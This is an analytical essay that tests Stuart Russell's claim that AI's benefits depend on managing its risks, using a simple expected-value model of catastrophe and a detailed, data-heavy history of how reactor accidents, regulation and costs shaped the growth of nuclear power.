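Someone can also accept that a thing has benefits without thinking about them. Russell takes Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg to mean that anyone who brings up AI's risks is ignoring its benefits, or even negating them. Line 3 answers the charge of negating the benefits but not the charge of ignoring them. A campaigner who opposes a new motorway because of traffic noise has to believe that people would drive on it. But she may never have considered how much time those drivers would save, and she is certainly against the motorway. Similarly, a belief in AI's dangers might presuppose its benefits, but a person who holds that belief could still ignore the benefits and oppose AI. The case against (b) therefore has to rest mainly on the other half of Russell's argument.

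### Whether benefits require safety

Russell wrote, "If the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits." This is nearly true if the risk is extinction. Extinction would not undo whatever benefits people had already received from AI, perhaps years of better medicine, but it would prevent any more.

The claim needs another explanation for accidents that people survive, and Russell gave one in his conversation with Pinker. If nobody addresses the risks, he said, the public will reject the technology, "or we won't even have a choice to reject it". The last clause refers again to extinction, but the rejection he predicts is a backlash, which depends on how voters, governments and customers behave after an accident.

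Russell's evidence that benefits require safety is nuclear power, which by his account grew only about a tenth as fast after Chernobyl as before. Even if accidents caused all of that slowdown, nuclear power kept growing. Russell also mentioned his house in France, where most of the electricity is nuclear, cheap and reliable. His example supports only the weaker claim that accidents can greatly reduce a technology's benefits in some countries while others continue to enjoy them. Pinker drew the opposite lesson from the same history and blamed irrational fear for the lost reactors.

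Other technologies have delivered enormous benefits with their risks only partly under control. Cars are useful even though road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, a figure Pinker cited to show how many lives self-driving cars might save. AI could likewise be worth having even if it sometimes gives bad medical advice or helps a fraudster.

Russell's two nuclear comparisons differ in whether the benefits depend on containment. A fusion device that cannot contain its fuel produces no useful energy. A fission reactor can produce electricity without a containment building, as the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl had done for about two years. Some AI safety work resembles the fusion case, because a system that ignores what its users want is useless to them from the start. The harder problem resembles the fission case, where a system works well for years and then fails disastrously.

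Russell's sentence also leaves out probability. Suppose that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acts to prevent it. The benefits then have a 95 percent chance of arriving anyway, and someone willing to gamble might accept those odds. Russell can defend the claim that a higher chance of catastrophe lowers the expected benefit of AI.

### How much a lower risk is worth

One common definition of risk multiplies the probability of a bad event by its cost. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives the example of an AI model with a 1 percent chance of giving incorrect medical advice, where the average liability claim is $500,000. The expected cost is then $5,000 per consultation. Adding the good outcomes gives the expected value of developing AI:

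expected value = (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *B* is the value of AI's benefits without a catastrophe, and *L* is what people lose in a catastrophe, including their lives and what they already have. *B* and *L* are measured in the same units, with never developing AI set at zero. The formula assumes that a catastrophe wipes out all the benefits, so it assumes line 4 only for catastrophes.

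The same formula can be written as *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*), so lowering *p* by one percentage point raises its value by one hundredth of *B* + *L*. The table shows the effect of lowering *p* from 10 to 5 percent when *L* is 100.

| Benefits (*B*) | Expected value at *p* = 10% | Expected value at *p* = 5% | Gain from the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 890 | 945 | 55 |
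| 10,000 | 8,990 | 9,495 | 505 |

The same reduction in risk is worth about fifty times as much in the bottom row as in the top one, only because AI's benefits are larger there. Most of the value in the bottom row does not depend on *L*. With *B* at 1,000 and *L* at zero, the lower risk would still be worth 50. Someone who cared only about AI's benefits would therefore have good reason to give something up to reduce the risk.

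Russell's argument proves, against (b), that wanting a lower *p* doesn't imply a low opinion of AI, and that for any given *p* an enthusiast has more to gain from safety work than someone who expects little from the technology. It does not prove that everyone who warns about AI is an enthusiast, because lowering the risk has some value in every row, and a person who thinks *p* is high enough will prefer to have no AI at all. With *B* and *L* both at 100, that happens once *p* passes 50 percent. If *B* is 1,000 and *L* is still 100, *p* has to pass about 91 percent.

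Those thresholds fall steeply if *L* is much larger than *B*, as many people think it is for extinction. With *B* at 1,000 and *L* at a million, a risk of 0.1 percent is enough to make AI a bad bet. Pinker objects to this reasoning because a large enough *L* makes any danger that is not logically impossible look urgent. His example was the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, Pinker would want to ask whether that was a good idea. The reply is a good reason to think that the risk from AI is not infinitesimal, but it does not help anyone estimate that risk, and without an estimate the size of *L* can end up determining the conclusion.

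*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attempts a fuller calculation, in which a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept a one-off risk of extinction when AI took over only if it was below 0.28 percent. In the simpler formula used here, this corresponds to a loss about 356 times as large as the benefits. The planner would also pay at least 10 percent of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a risk as low as the one that Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic of AI risk, seems to accept. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But this comparison assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no existing safety programme can do.

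### Why this does not settle whether safety costs too much

The formula cannot settle claim (c), that safety work slows progress, because it has no term for the benefits lost to safety work. With *B* at 1,000, *L* at 100 and *p* at 10 percent, as before, the expected value is 890. A measure that halves the risk is worth taking if it uses up 2 percent of the benefits, since the expected value rises to 926, but not if it uses up 10 percent, through delay or in some other way, since the expected value falls to 850.

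Making *B* larger does not justify the measure that sacrifices more of the benefits. In this example, halving the risk is worth giving up at most about 5.8 percent of the benefits, and that limit falls towards 5.3 percent as *B* grows. People who think AI's benefits will be enormous have more to lose from both catastrophe and excessive caution. That is why Russell and Marc Andreessen can both start from the value of AI and reach such different conclusions.

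Russell describes an example of each kind of restraint from biology. In the 1970s, biologists worried that splicing genes from one organism into another might endanger human health. They agreed to a moratorium on such experiments, which gave way to safety guidelines matched to the risk of each experiment, and most of the research could go ahead. By contrast, more than fifty countries have prohibited altering the genes that a person's children inherit, and Russell judges that the consensus against it had held almost completely up to 2019. He cites this as evidence that people can refrain from research with "huge potential". It is equally evidence that restraint can leave potential benefits unused, even without an accident. A permanent ban on AI would reduce both *p* and *B* to zero.

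Some people accept everything Russell says about benefits but still oppose regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes one of them, McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" on the grounds that the benefits are certain while there is no consensus that the risks exist. But disagreement does not make *p* zero. Someone who gives equal weight to an expert who says 0 and another who says 10 percent should use 5 percent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* favours a different test for catastrophic dangers, taken from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which regulators should choose the least costly means of achieving their ends. This would rule out the more expensive of two equally effective measures, but it does not show whether the cheaper one is worth its cost.

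At a workshop in 2018, Russell's research centre asked participants what they would do if they knew that superintelligent AI would arrive within a decade. Russell answered that he would persuade developers to hold off on machines that act in the world on their own and instead build an "Oracle", a system that only answers questions. He thought that an Oracle would be easier to control and still worth trillions of dollars. It would also mean giving up superintelligent robots and assistants, so he was offering to give up part of *B* for a lower *p*. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much *B* and *p* would each fall, and he did not give those figures in his 2019 argument.

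## How reactor accidents affected the growth of nuclear power

To support his claim that benefits require safety, Russell wrote in his magazine article that the disasters at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima "severely curtailed the growth of the nuclear industry". Growth certainly slowed, but it is harder to work out how much the accidents contributed, because American power companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before the first one.

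### The three accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. About half of the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 0.01 millisieverts, compared with the about 2.4 millisieverts that people typically receive from natural sources in a year. Later studies found no detectable effect on their health.

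Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986, operators' mistakes and a badly flawed design caused explosions that destroyed a reactor and started a fire, which released radioactive material for about nine days. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. According to the United Nations committee that studies radiation, about 530,000 recovery workers received an average dose of about 120 millisieverts, and 115,000 evacuees received an average of about 30. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed thyroid cancer in more than 6,000 people exposed as children or teenagers, many of whom had drunk contaminated milk, and 15 had died of it. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Estimates that include tiny doses across Europe are several times higher, but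 nobody can check them, because the extra cancers could not be distinguished from millions of ordinary ones. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) puts the area that needed evacuation at 3,110 square kilometres, which is larger than Luxembourg.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The UN committee has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute to radiation. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. Officials attribute far more deaths, over 2,300 in Fukushima Prefecture and mostly among old people, to causes such as the stress of evacuation and interrupted medical care.

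### Checking Russell's figure

According to Russell, the world's net yearly gain in nuclear capacity between 1991 and 2010 was "about a tenth" of what it had been just before Chernobyl. Capacity is the power reactors can produce at full output, and the net gain is the capacity added minus the capacity lost when reactors closed.

Earth Policy Institute's *World Cumulative Installed Nuclear Electricity-Generating Capacity, 1970-2008* (2009) puts world nuclear capacity at 135 gigawatts at the end of 1980, 250 at the end of 1985, and 328 at the end of 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Capacity Trend* puts it at 371 gigawatts at the end of 2010. Capacity therefore grew by an average of 23 gigawatts a year between the end of 1980 and the end of 1985, and by a little over 2 gigawatts a year between the end of 1990 and the end of 2010. The later rate was about 9 percent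 of the earlier one, so Russell's figure is right.

The cause of the slowdown is less obvious from the yearly numbers. The world added 26 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1986, 21 in 1987, 13 in 1988 and 8 in 1990, and capacity shrank slightly in 1991. Growth faded over five years because reactors take a long time to build, and those that opened in the late 1980s had been under construction well before Chernobyl. Some of the decline in the early 1990s therefore came from a lack of orders in the late 1970s and early 1980s, before the accident.

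Fukushima cannot explain any of Russell's figure, because it happened in 2011. The IAEA's total fell by 20 gigawatts that year.

### Why American orders collapsed

The table shows when demand for new reactors disappeared in the United States, which had more reactors than any other country. The figures come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, published by the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency.

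| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors licensed to operate at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |

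Reactor orders fell by 90 percent between 1973 and 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Power companies made 53 of their 124 cancellations before 1979. They cancelled 23 orders in 1977 and 1978 and 48 from 1979 to 1982, or about 12 a year in both periods. This comparison slightly understates any effect of the accident, because fewer unfinished reactors were left to cancel by 1982.

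The most important change before 1979 was that demand for electricity began to grow more slowly. Koomey and Hultman (2011) report in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that American demand grew by about 7 percent a year from around 1960 until the oil crisis of 1973, and by about 3 percent a year afterward. Demand doubles in ten years at the faster rate but takes more than twenty at the slower one, so a company that has planned for 7 percent growth ends up with far too many power stations. Companies normally aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need to meet the year's peak demand. Their margin reached 35 percent in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984.

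The companies reacted quickly. By the end of September 1974, they had deferred 70 reactors they had already ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Reactors were affected more than other power stations because they cost more and took longer to build.

Koomey and Hultman also blame high interest rates, which matter greatly for a plant that must be paid for years before it earns anything. But rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, so the peak helps explain the later cancellations but not the collapse in orders after 1973. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon after the accident, reported that construction costs had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because of tighter regulation.

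Government investigators at the time reached similar conclusions. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gave five main reasons why companies were cancelling or delaying power stations of all kinds. The first was slower growth in demand, followed by difficulty raising money, slow regulation, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and construction problems.

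The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the 100 reactors that companies had cancelled by the end of 1982. The companies cited lower demand forecasts in about half the cases. Trouble raising money was the only reason for five cancellations and contributed to 39 others. Regulation contributed to 37 but was never the only reason. In 18 cases, the company cancelled at least partly because other sources of electricity had become more attractive. Companies may not be candid about why their projects failed, since a firm that has wasted hundreds of millions of dollars would rather blame a forecast or a regulator than its own managers. The agency therefore compared the stated reasons with industry-wide data and found that demand forecasts had indeed fallen.

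The Three Mile Island accident still set back nuclear power. Afterwards, regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and required new evacuation plans. They granted no full-power licences in 1979 and two in 1980, compared with four in each of the two years before the accident. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules made reactors already under construction slower and more expensive to finish, though they could not say by how much.

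American companies then ordered no new reactors for about thirty years, which the slump of the 1970s does not fully explain. Interest rates came down again, and the surplus of power stations could not last forever. Perhaps orders would have recovered if the accident had not frightened investors and the public. Koomey and Hultman doubt this, partly because a 1978 law had opened electricity generation to independent companies. In the competitive markets that followed, investors rather than customers had to pay when a reactor went over budget. Koomey and Hultman conclude that such changes together mattered more than the accident, but add that "we will probably never know for sure". Their evidence, which is mostly about timing, rules out the accident as the cause of the collapse in orders but is much weaker on why orders did not recover.

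### What Chernobyl changed

*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) counted only a handful of studies that had tried to measure the effect of accidents statistically. One of them, by Fuhrmann in 2012, tested accidents and other possible influences on reactor construction, and found that economic development significantly increased construction.

In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They compared how many operating reactors each country gained or lost per year before and after Chernobyl. In their simplest calculation, the average country gained 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. When they allowed for national income or for each country's existing trend, the drop was between 0.6 and 0.7. It was larger in the 15 democracies,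 at between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors a year. In the other 19 countries it was at most 0.3, and in the simplest calculation there was no drop.

Chernobyl affected every country at once, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison, and its estimate of the accident's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1986. The study also counts operating reactors rather than orders, which is a serious problem for its estimate for the United States. The number of licensed reactors there rose from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 at the end of 1990 and then stopped rising. All of them had been ordered by 1973, because companies cancelled every later order. American growth would therefore have stopped around 1990 even without Chernobyl, unless companies had begun ordering again in the meantime. Yet Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend and conclude that the United States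 lost 173 reactors after Chernobyl.

The evidence about politics is better because it compares people within the same country. After the accident, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became less likely to vote for nuclear power, a pattern that had not existed before. The change was concentrated in close votes. American newspapers that depended more on fossil fuel advertising also began printing more articles against nuclear power. Doubling a newspaper's share of such advertising was associated with an increase of more than 20 percent in these articles.

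In Britain, the miners' unions openly sponsored some members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these members made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than would otherwise have been expected, a large increase given that the average for all members was 0.02. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and those sponsored by the miners did not start talking more about health in general. It therefore seems unlikely that they had simply become more worried about safety.

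The researchers labelled each congressional bill as for or against nuclear power, and some of these labels are debatable. Their example of an anti-nuclear bill would have set up permanent stores for radioactive waste, which many reactor owners wanted. But the British and newspaper results do not depend on the labels. Together, those results suggest that Chernobyl gave an effective argument to old opponents of nuclear power such as the coal industry, which had been lobbying against it long before the accident.

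Ordinary voters changed their minds too. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compares voting in parts of Sweden that received different amounts of fallout from Chernobyl. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, it finds that people in more contaminated areas were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which opposed nuclear power and entered parliament in 1988. Where the fallout landed depended on rain and wind rather than local politics, so this is good evidence that the accident itself changed votes. The study does not show how many reactors Sweden would have built without the accident.

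Italy is the clearest case of a country that gave up nuclear power because of Chernobyl. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and the country's last reactors closed in 1990.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident led the governments of Germany and Japan to close working reactors. The loss to a country is clearer when its government closes a working reactor than when a company never orders one.

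Even in Germany, the reactor closures had causes besides the Fukushima accident. emLab's *Out of phase*, by one of the economists who studied the closures, mentions the country's "long history of anti-nuclear sentiment". Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010. After Fukushima, the government reversed that decision within days and closed the oldest reactors.

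Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used hourly power station data and a machine-learning model to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the paper put the total at $12.2 billion, including the cost of about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published range is lower, but the researchers still concluded that policymakers could consider the closures worthwhile only if they greatly overestimated the likelihood or cost of a reactor accident.

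Japan shut down all its reactors and replaced their output with expensive imported fuel. In a 2019 paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used regional differences in the resulting electricity price increases to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which have a little over a quarter of Japan's population. They compared this with an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. World Nuclear News reported the study under the headline *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*.

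That headline overstates the evidence. The calculation leaves out the harm from burning more fossil fuel, which would make the shutdown look worse, but it also leaves out the chance that another earthquake would have damaged a reactor before engineers had checked and strengthened it. Japan could have done those checks without keeping nearly all its reactors closed for years, so the case against the long shutdown is stronger than the case against a short one.

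These studies support both Russell and his critics. Germany and Japan lost the benefits of reactors that the tsunami had not touched because people no longer trusted the technology, as Russell's argument predicts. But those reactors were no more dangerous after the accident than before, although people had learned more about the danger. Either a safer plant at Fukushima or a calmer response from the German government would have prevented the loss.

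The accident's effect on new construction is harder to judge. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that the nuclear industry faced substantial economic obstacles worldwide before Fukushima, as the American industry had before 1979.

### Lives and emissions

In the best-known estimate of the lives saved by nuclear power, Kharecha and Hansen calculated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, along with emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They assumed that without reactors the world would have burned mostly coal, and they used death rates for each fuel from European studies. Because the estimate covers only reactors that were built, it does not depend on guesses about what else companies might have built, but it also does not measure the harm that resulted from the accidents.

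Lang (2017) tried to estimate the benefits of the reactors that nobody built. He assumed that nuclear power had kept spreading and getting cheaper at its early rates until 2015. In his most favourable scenario, the extra reactors would have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They would also have replaced all the world's coal power by 2015, and reactors would have cost about a tenth of what they actually did.

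Early growth rates seldom last, but Lang's scenario needs this one to continue for some forty years, including through the slump in demand that left the United States with surplus power stations. His trends also broke in the late 1960s and the 1970s, before Chernobyl in 1986 and, in most countries, before Three Mile Island in 1979, so those accidents did not cause the break there. His figures therefore estimate the effect of everything that held nuclear power back and should not be attributed to the accidents.

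Makarin and colleagues attribute the losses they estimate to Chernobyl. They multiply 0.3 missing reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389. Satellite data from 2001 to 2020 show that the air in cities became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened nearby, and the researchers infer from this that one more plant saves about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying the two figures gives 318 million years of life lost.

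They warn readers not to take this number literally, with good reason. It depends on the estimate of missing reactors, so it has the same weaknesses. It also seems to mix up units, because the effect on air pollution is measured per plant, and a plant often has several reactors, while the 389 are individual reactors. If a typical plant has two reactors, the result falls by about half.

More reactors would also have meant more accidents. If the 389 had opened at a steady pace over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. The world has had three accidents with meltdowns at commercial power stations in very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate the extra reactors would have had about one more. Even another Chernobyl would barely have reduced a benefit of hundreds of millions of years of life, although it might have led to another round of closures. Newer designs should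 be safer than the historical rate implies. Makarin and colleagues found that after 1986 democracies kept old reactors running longer, and that old reactors have more incidents, so building fewer reactors reduced the danger less than one might expect.

WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates that the phase-out had caused 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide emissions and some 24,000 early deaths by March 2026. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, and its estimate implies somewhat more deaths per year than the economists' early figure of 1,100. The estimate at least concerns reactors that Germany had already built. Hourly data from Jarvis and colleagues support its main assumption, that Germany would have burned less coal if it had kept them.

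### The revival

Nuclear reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and their capacity reached 400 gigawatts, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. But demand for electricity has grown faster, so nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 9 percent.

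Russell listed Italy, Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland as countries that had abandoned nuclear power or planned to. Only Germany has since carried out its plan in full, closing its last three reactors in April 2023. Taiwan, which was not on the list, shut its last reactor in May 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*.

Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Three of its reactors closed that year anyway, but two were still running in December, and the government has agreed to keep them open until 2035. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 that would allow nuclear power again, and the Swiss government proposed lifting the ban on new plants that voters had accepted in 2017. Spain still planned to close its reactors between 2027 and 2035, although in 2025 the owners of the first plant due to close asked to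 run it until 2030. Accidents did not prompt every phase-out. Belgium passed its law in 2003, seventeen years after Chernobyl and eight before Fukushima, when Green parties were in government.

Outside Asia and Russia, new construction remains rare. Work began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, according to the World Nuclear Association. In the past forty years, only 2009 and 2010 had more construction starts, so a recovery was under way just before Fukushima. In 2025 three reactors started up and seven closed, four of them because of political decisions. A campaigner against nuclear power, writing in RenewEconomy, counted four start-ups but also pointed out that the number of working reactors fell.

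Governments' plans are much larger. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) says that meeting national targets and keeping existing reactors open would be enough to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. To reach that goal, the world would eventually have to build reactors about six times as fast as it does now. Reactors with a total capacity of 82 gigawatts were under construction when the report came out.

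Part of the new demand comes from AI, because data centres need large amounts of electricity at all hours. In September 2024 Constellation Energy announced that it would reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the output to Microsoft for twenty years. This reactor was not damaged when the one next to it melted down, but the accident kept it closed until 1985. It then ran until 2019, when it shut because it was losing money in competition with cheap natural gas. Constellation has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it in 2027. The US Department of Energy lent the company $1 billion for the project in November 2025.

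## Whether regulation and fear, rather than accidents, held nuclear power back

Critics of AI safety agree with Russell that the world lost a great deal of nuclear power, but they blame fear and the rules it produced. Andrew Ng made this argument in March 2026 in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He wrote that oil companies "worked for years to create fear of nuclear energy", and that overblown safety concerns then stifled reactor construction. By his account, millions of people died early from other power stations' air pollution, and carbon dioxide emissions rose enormously. He worries that overblown concerns about AI will similarly harm people who would benefit from its faster development.

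Ng also concluded that federal law should override state laws restricting AI development, as the White House had just proposed, because a bad law in one state could hold back development everywhere. He would still limit uses of AI that harm people. Nuclear history gives the proposal little support, because the rules Ng blames came from the federal government, and American states may not set their own radiation safety standards for reactors.

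Ng's letter gives no source for its account of nuclear power. The claim about millions of deaths depends on how many reactors companies would otherwise have built, and Lang's estimate of up to 9.5 million assumed about forty years of unbroken growth. On the claim about oil companies, Makarin and colleagues found that politicians and newspapers that received fossil fuel money turned against nuclear power, but only after Chernobyl. If the accident made the lobbying effective, Ng's explanation and Russell's overlap.

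### How caution could price reactors out of the market

Ng does not explain how fear stopped power companies from building, but the engineer Jack Devanney does in his book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. Crawford (2021), a writer who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, summarised the book at length.

American regulators use the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in direct proportion to the dose of radiation, however small, and doses add up over a lifetime. Devanney thinks this greatly exaggerates the danger of small doses, because cells repair broken DNA and cope much better with damage spread over years than with the same damage all at once. He would replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve, on which every dose carries some risk but small doses carry very little.

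If every dose does some harm, there is a case for reducing doses even when they are already below the legal limit. Operators must therefore keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Devanney argues that regulators consider a precaution reasonable as long as nuclear power still costs about as much as its competitors. Any saving engineers find then lets regulators require another precaution, so nuclear power can never become cheaper than coal. In his newsletter, Devanney says this is why nuclear costs rose along with coal prices in the 1970s. The precautions remained in place when coal became cheaper again after 1980.

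Regulators also applied new rules to plants that were partly built. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, government auditors counted 23 cases by 1974 in which builders had to tear out and rebuild a part, or add one, because requirements had changed. Construction began in 1968, and the owner expected to finish in 1973 for $300 million. The plant opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. Prices in general roughly doubled between 1973 and 1981, so the real cost was nearly three times the original estimate.

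The last part of Devanney's argument is about the incentives of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which gets no credit for approving a reactor that works well but takes the blame for one that fails. It also bills applicants by the hour, at close to $300 when Devanney wrote, so a slow review earns it more than a quick one. Approval takes several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Devanney thinks most of the staff joined the agency because they like nuclear power, and he does not accuse them of hostility to it.

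Since the 1980s, the NRC's own rules have required it to show that most new demands on existing plants are worth what they cost. But this protection doesn't extend to companies applying for a licence to build a plant. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the agency to regulate in a way that does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, which suggests that the agency's critics were at least partly right.

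### What the radiation rules cost

The no-threshold model does not by itself make accidents look terrible. The NRC has used it to estimate that an extra 1 millisievert a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent (Pappas, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, Scientific American, 2026). At that rate, the average dose of 0.01 millisieverts that two million people received from the Three Mile Island accident would eventually kill about one of them, while about 400,000 would die of cancer anyway. Applied consistently, the model implies that the accident did almost no harm to health.

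The model may also be roughly right. Large studies of nuclear workers suggest that low doses cause some cancers. This is evidence against a safe threshold, though Devanney's curve has no such threshold either.

The collapse in reactor orders is hard to explain by ALARA because of the timing. Loewen (2011), in a history of the principle for the American Nuclear Society, writes that it became law in 1977, by which time orders had already collapsed. However, a rule from the start of the 1970s required operators to keep doses "as low as practicable", so the principle could have had some effect before 1977.

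In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to review both ALARA and the no-threshold model. The Energy Department dropped ALARA for its own sites in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the NRC proposed dropping ALARA too but keeping the model, because no alternative had enough scientific support. The limit for members of the public would stay at 1 millisievert a year above background radiation. Operators would not have to reduce a dose already below 0.25 millisieverts, and between the two levels they could weigh the cost of a reduction against its benefit.

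The NRC expects the change to save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, while a new plant can cost more than $30 billion. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist whom Pappas interviewed, partly agrees with the critics. She said operators drove doses as low as possible and the "reasonable" part of ALARA "got lost". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the nuclear industry, defends ALARA in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* as an established way to protect workers and the public.

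The $9.53 million estimate cannot show what engineers in the 1970s would have left out of their designs without ALARA. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects no major changes at the large reactors already running, but thinks clearer rules could help companies design and build smaller ones faster.

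Other estimates of what regulation costs are much higher. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, put the total burden at $60 million a year for an average plant. A plant with one large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the burden would add about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is enough to close an old plant that barely makes money, and the think tank found at least six plants where the burden was larger than the profit. But it is too little to explain why American reactors cost two or three times as much to build as Devanney thinks they should.

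Many of Devanney's best examples also have little to do with ALARA. One plant design needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 and 1,267,000 yards by 1978, a period when regulators would not let many signals share a wire. From 1972, designers had to prepare for a large pipe breaking completely and instantly, which Devanney says steel cannot do. Both rules were about accidents rather than routine doses, so they could remain in force even if ALARA were abolished. Devanney responds that an irrational fear of small doses makes people treat any damage to a reactor core as a public health disaster.

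### What made American reactors expensive

The most detailed study of construction costs is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020). It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the builders had finished the plant in a night. In most industries, costs fall as companies gain experience, but across 107 American nuclear plants, the cost of a new plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Standard designs did not help, as the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four most widely built designs.

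A study of costs from 1976 to 1987 divided the cost of a plant with one standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, planning and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase over that period. The reactor model stayed the same, so companies were mostly paying more for the work around it.

The figure of 72 percent does not rule out regulation as a cause, because extra rules would show up as extra hours of engineering and supervision. A government cost database, last updated in 1988, listed the growing number of safety rules and standards among the causes. It also listed constant redesign to meet new requirements, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the low morale that resulted. But nobody measured how much each of these added.

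Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure this for the steel and concrete containment building, whose direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

| Source of the increase | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research and redesign | 30% | A steel shell five times as thick |
| Safety checks that interrupted construction | 30% | NRC inspectors based at the site |
| Other losses of efficiency on site | 40% | Crews waiting for tools and materials |

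The middle row covers only the containment building, whose direct cost was just 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. People sometimes misquote it as the share of all nuclear costs that regulation causes. Even for the containment building, 30 percent is probably too low, because some of the redesign was also for safety. For example, the thicker shell was part of a new cooling system that depends less on operators in an emergency. Rule changes may also have contributed indirectly to the efficiency losses in the last row.

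Bad management also contributed. In interviews, construction workers said they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews. A survey at six plants attributed 27 percent of the unproductive time to missing tools and materials, which would be about a fifth of the working day.

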